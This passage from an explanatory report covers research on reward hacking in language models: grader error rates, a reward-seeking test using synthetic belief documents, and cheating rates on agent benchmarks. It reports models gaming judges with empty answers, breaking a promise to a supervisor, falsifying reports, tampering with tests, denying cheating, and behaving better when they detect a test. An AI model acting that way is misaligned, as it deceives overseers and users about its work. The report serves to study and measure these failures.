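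Using multiple seeds matters even more when a run either hacks the reward fully or not at all. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained against an LLM judge collapsed on 5 of 10 seeds, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. If half of all runs collapse, the chance of missing the problem is 50% with one run, 12.5% with three and about 3% with five.

The company should also test a second family of models if it wants its conclusion to hold beyond its own assistant. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Other families can respond differently to the same flaw. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it unexpectedly hard to get models to hack in this testbed using reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3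 models do not readily extend hacking from one problem to another. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended hacking to other problems much more readily.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi also propose a reporting protocol, because the studies they reviewed rarely described the grader in enough detail for anyone to reproduce its errors. They wrote it for RLVR, but most of it suits RLHF too. For the grader, they ask for its version and settings, and for the rates at which it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Subtracting both rates from one gives

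J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

J is the average reward of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that flips a fair coin accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so its J is 0. The placebo arm shows what training does when J is 0.

When a grader's errors are random, theory predicts that the policy learns more slowly as J falls towards zero and gets worse if J is negative. In practice, policies differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), and a Qwen2.5 model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the noise. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30% (J = 0.4). J is even less informative about errors that the policy can learn to trigger, because these become more common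 during training.

An audit of the grader before training can soon go out of date, so the protocol includes measuring the grader's error rates on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training. Gupta and Joshi cite one grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. An RLHF reward model gives scores instead of verdicts, so a team can report how often it scores the better of two answers higher at both points.

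The protocol's other main requests are:

- a measure of true quality alongside the training reward, at both the final and the best checkpoint;
- the number of seeds, or the variation between them;
- baselines trained on a random reward and on a reward for format alone;
- test questions newer than the model, and a check for questions it has already seen;
- results for individual problems and categories as well as the average.

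Each team needs its own baselines because a format reward can raise accuracy in one experiment and lower it in another. In the small experiment on answer extraction, rewarding only the use of the tags raised their use from 43.8% to 100% but cut accuracy from 22.8% to 2.5%. A format reward had raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 13.8 points.

Checking results on individual problems can reveal losses that an average hides. In one study, models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Presumably, they had become more reliable on problems they could already solve.

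### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

All these measurements concern the quality of the answers, so they cannot show whether a model writes good answers because users want them or because it expects a grader to reward them. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, but they may behave differently when the grader is absent or wrong.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether the model's behaviour followed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows those beliefs.

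The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, that describe a world in which the grader has a certain preference, and then fine-tuned the model on them. The documents never show an AI acting on the preference, so the model has no examples of that behaviour to imitate. They used documents rather than stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave as the tester seems to want.

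Changing only the belief about the grader turned out not to work. A model that learns the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to serve them. Each set of documents therefore gives the grader and another party opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learns the same preferences the other way round. For two styles of code, A and B, the measure is

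The control compares two conditions. In the first, the grader rewards A and users want B. In the second, the grader rewards B and users want A. The measure is the rate of A in the first condition minus the rate of A in the second.

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preferences over users', and a negative result means the reverse. The researchers usually convert each rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

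To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader, though it had moved towards users compared with the original model. The researchers think this version's training was less successful. A single measurement may still be biased towards the grader, so changes between models are more trustworthy than absolute values.

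They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional EU law. This suggests that the increase was not just later checkpoints responding more to any new belief.

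In the test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who demand that the task be finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

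| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task changed the late checkpoint's behavior little, since it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, even though its developers now supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost. This model could therefore score well on an ordinary honesty test just because it believed the test rewarded honesty.

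Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they tampered with the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

The hacking models have had more reinforcement learning than the originals and have also learned to hack, so a better control would be a model trained on the same problems with the tests protected. The o3 result comes from a single run and cannot show which part of the training made the model more reward-seeking. A company could find out by applying the same documents to its placebo and real-reward policies. If only the real-reward policy became more responsive to the grader, the information in the reward must have been the cause.

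But a result of zero would be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models did not always recall the new beliefs during a task. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for.

### Lower cheating rates in the newest models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results in which some of the newest models rarely cheated. The reward-hacking benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models from the same month, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus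 5.5, 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, and 62.8% for Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The differences between the highest and lowest rates are far too large to be chance, but the differences among the best models are less certain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%, so the ranking at the top may depend on which scenarios Gray Swan included.

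In July 2026, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A low rate of reward hacking can also mean that a model recognises tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Since nothing else in the prompt changed, the line must have caused the drop. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it knew it was being watched, or because it inferred from the line that shortcuts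 were unwelcome, which the original prompt had left open. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Gray Swan's figures do not show why the newer models cheat less, because their developers changed many things between versions and the benchmark has no arm that isolates any one change. A developer could measure cheating in its own control arms, with and without the added line. If a remedy lowers the cheating rate only when the line is present, it has taught the model to behave well in tests and may do little for users.
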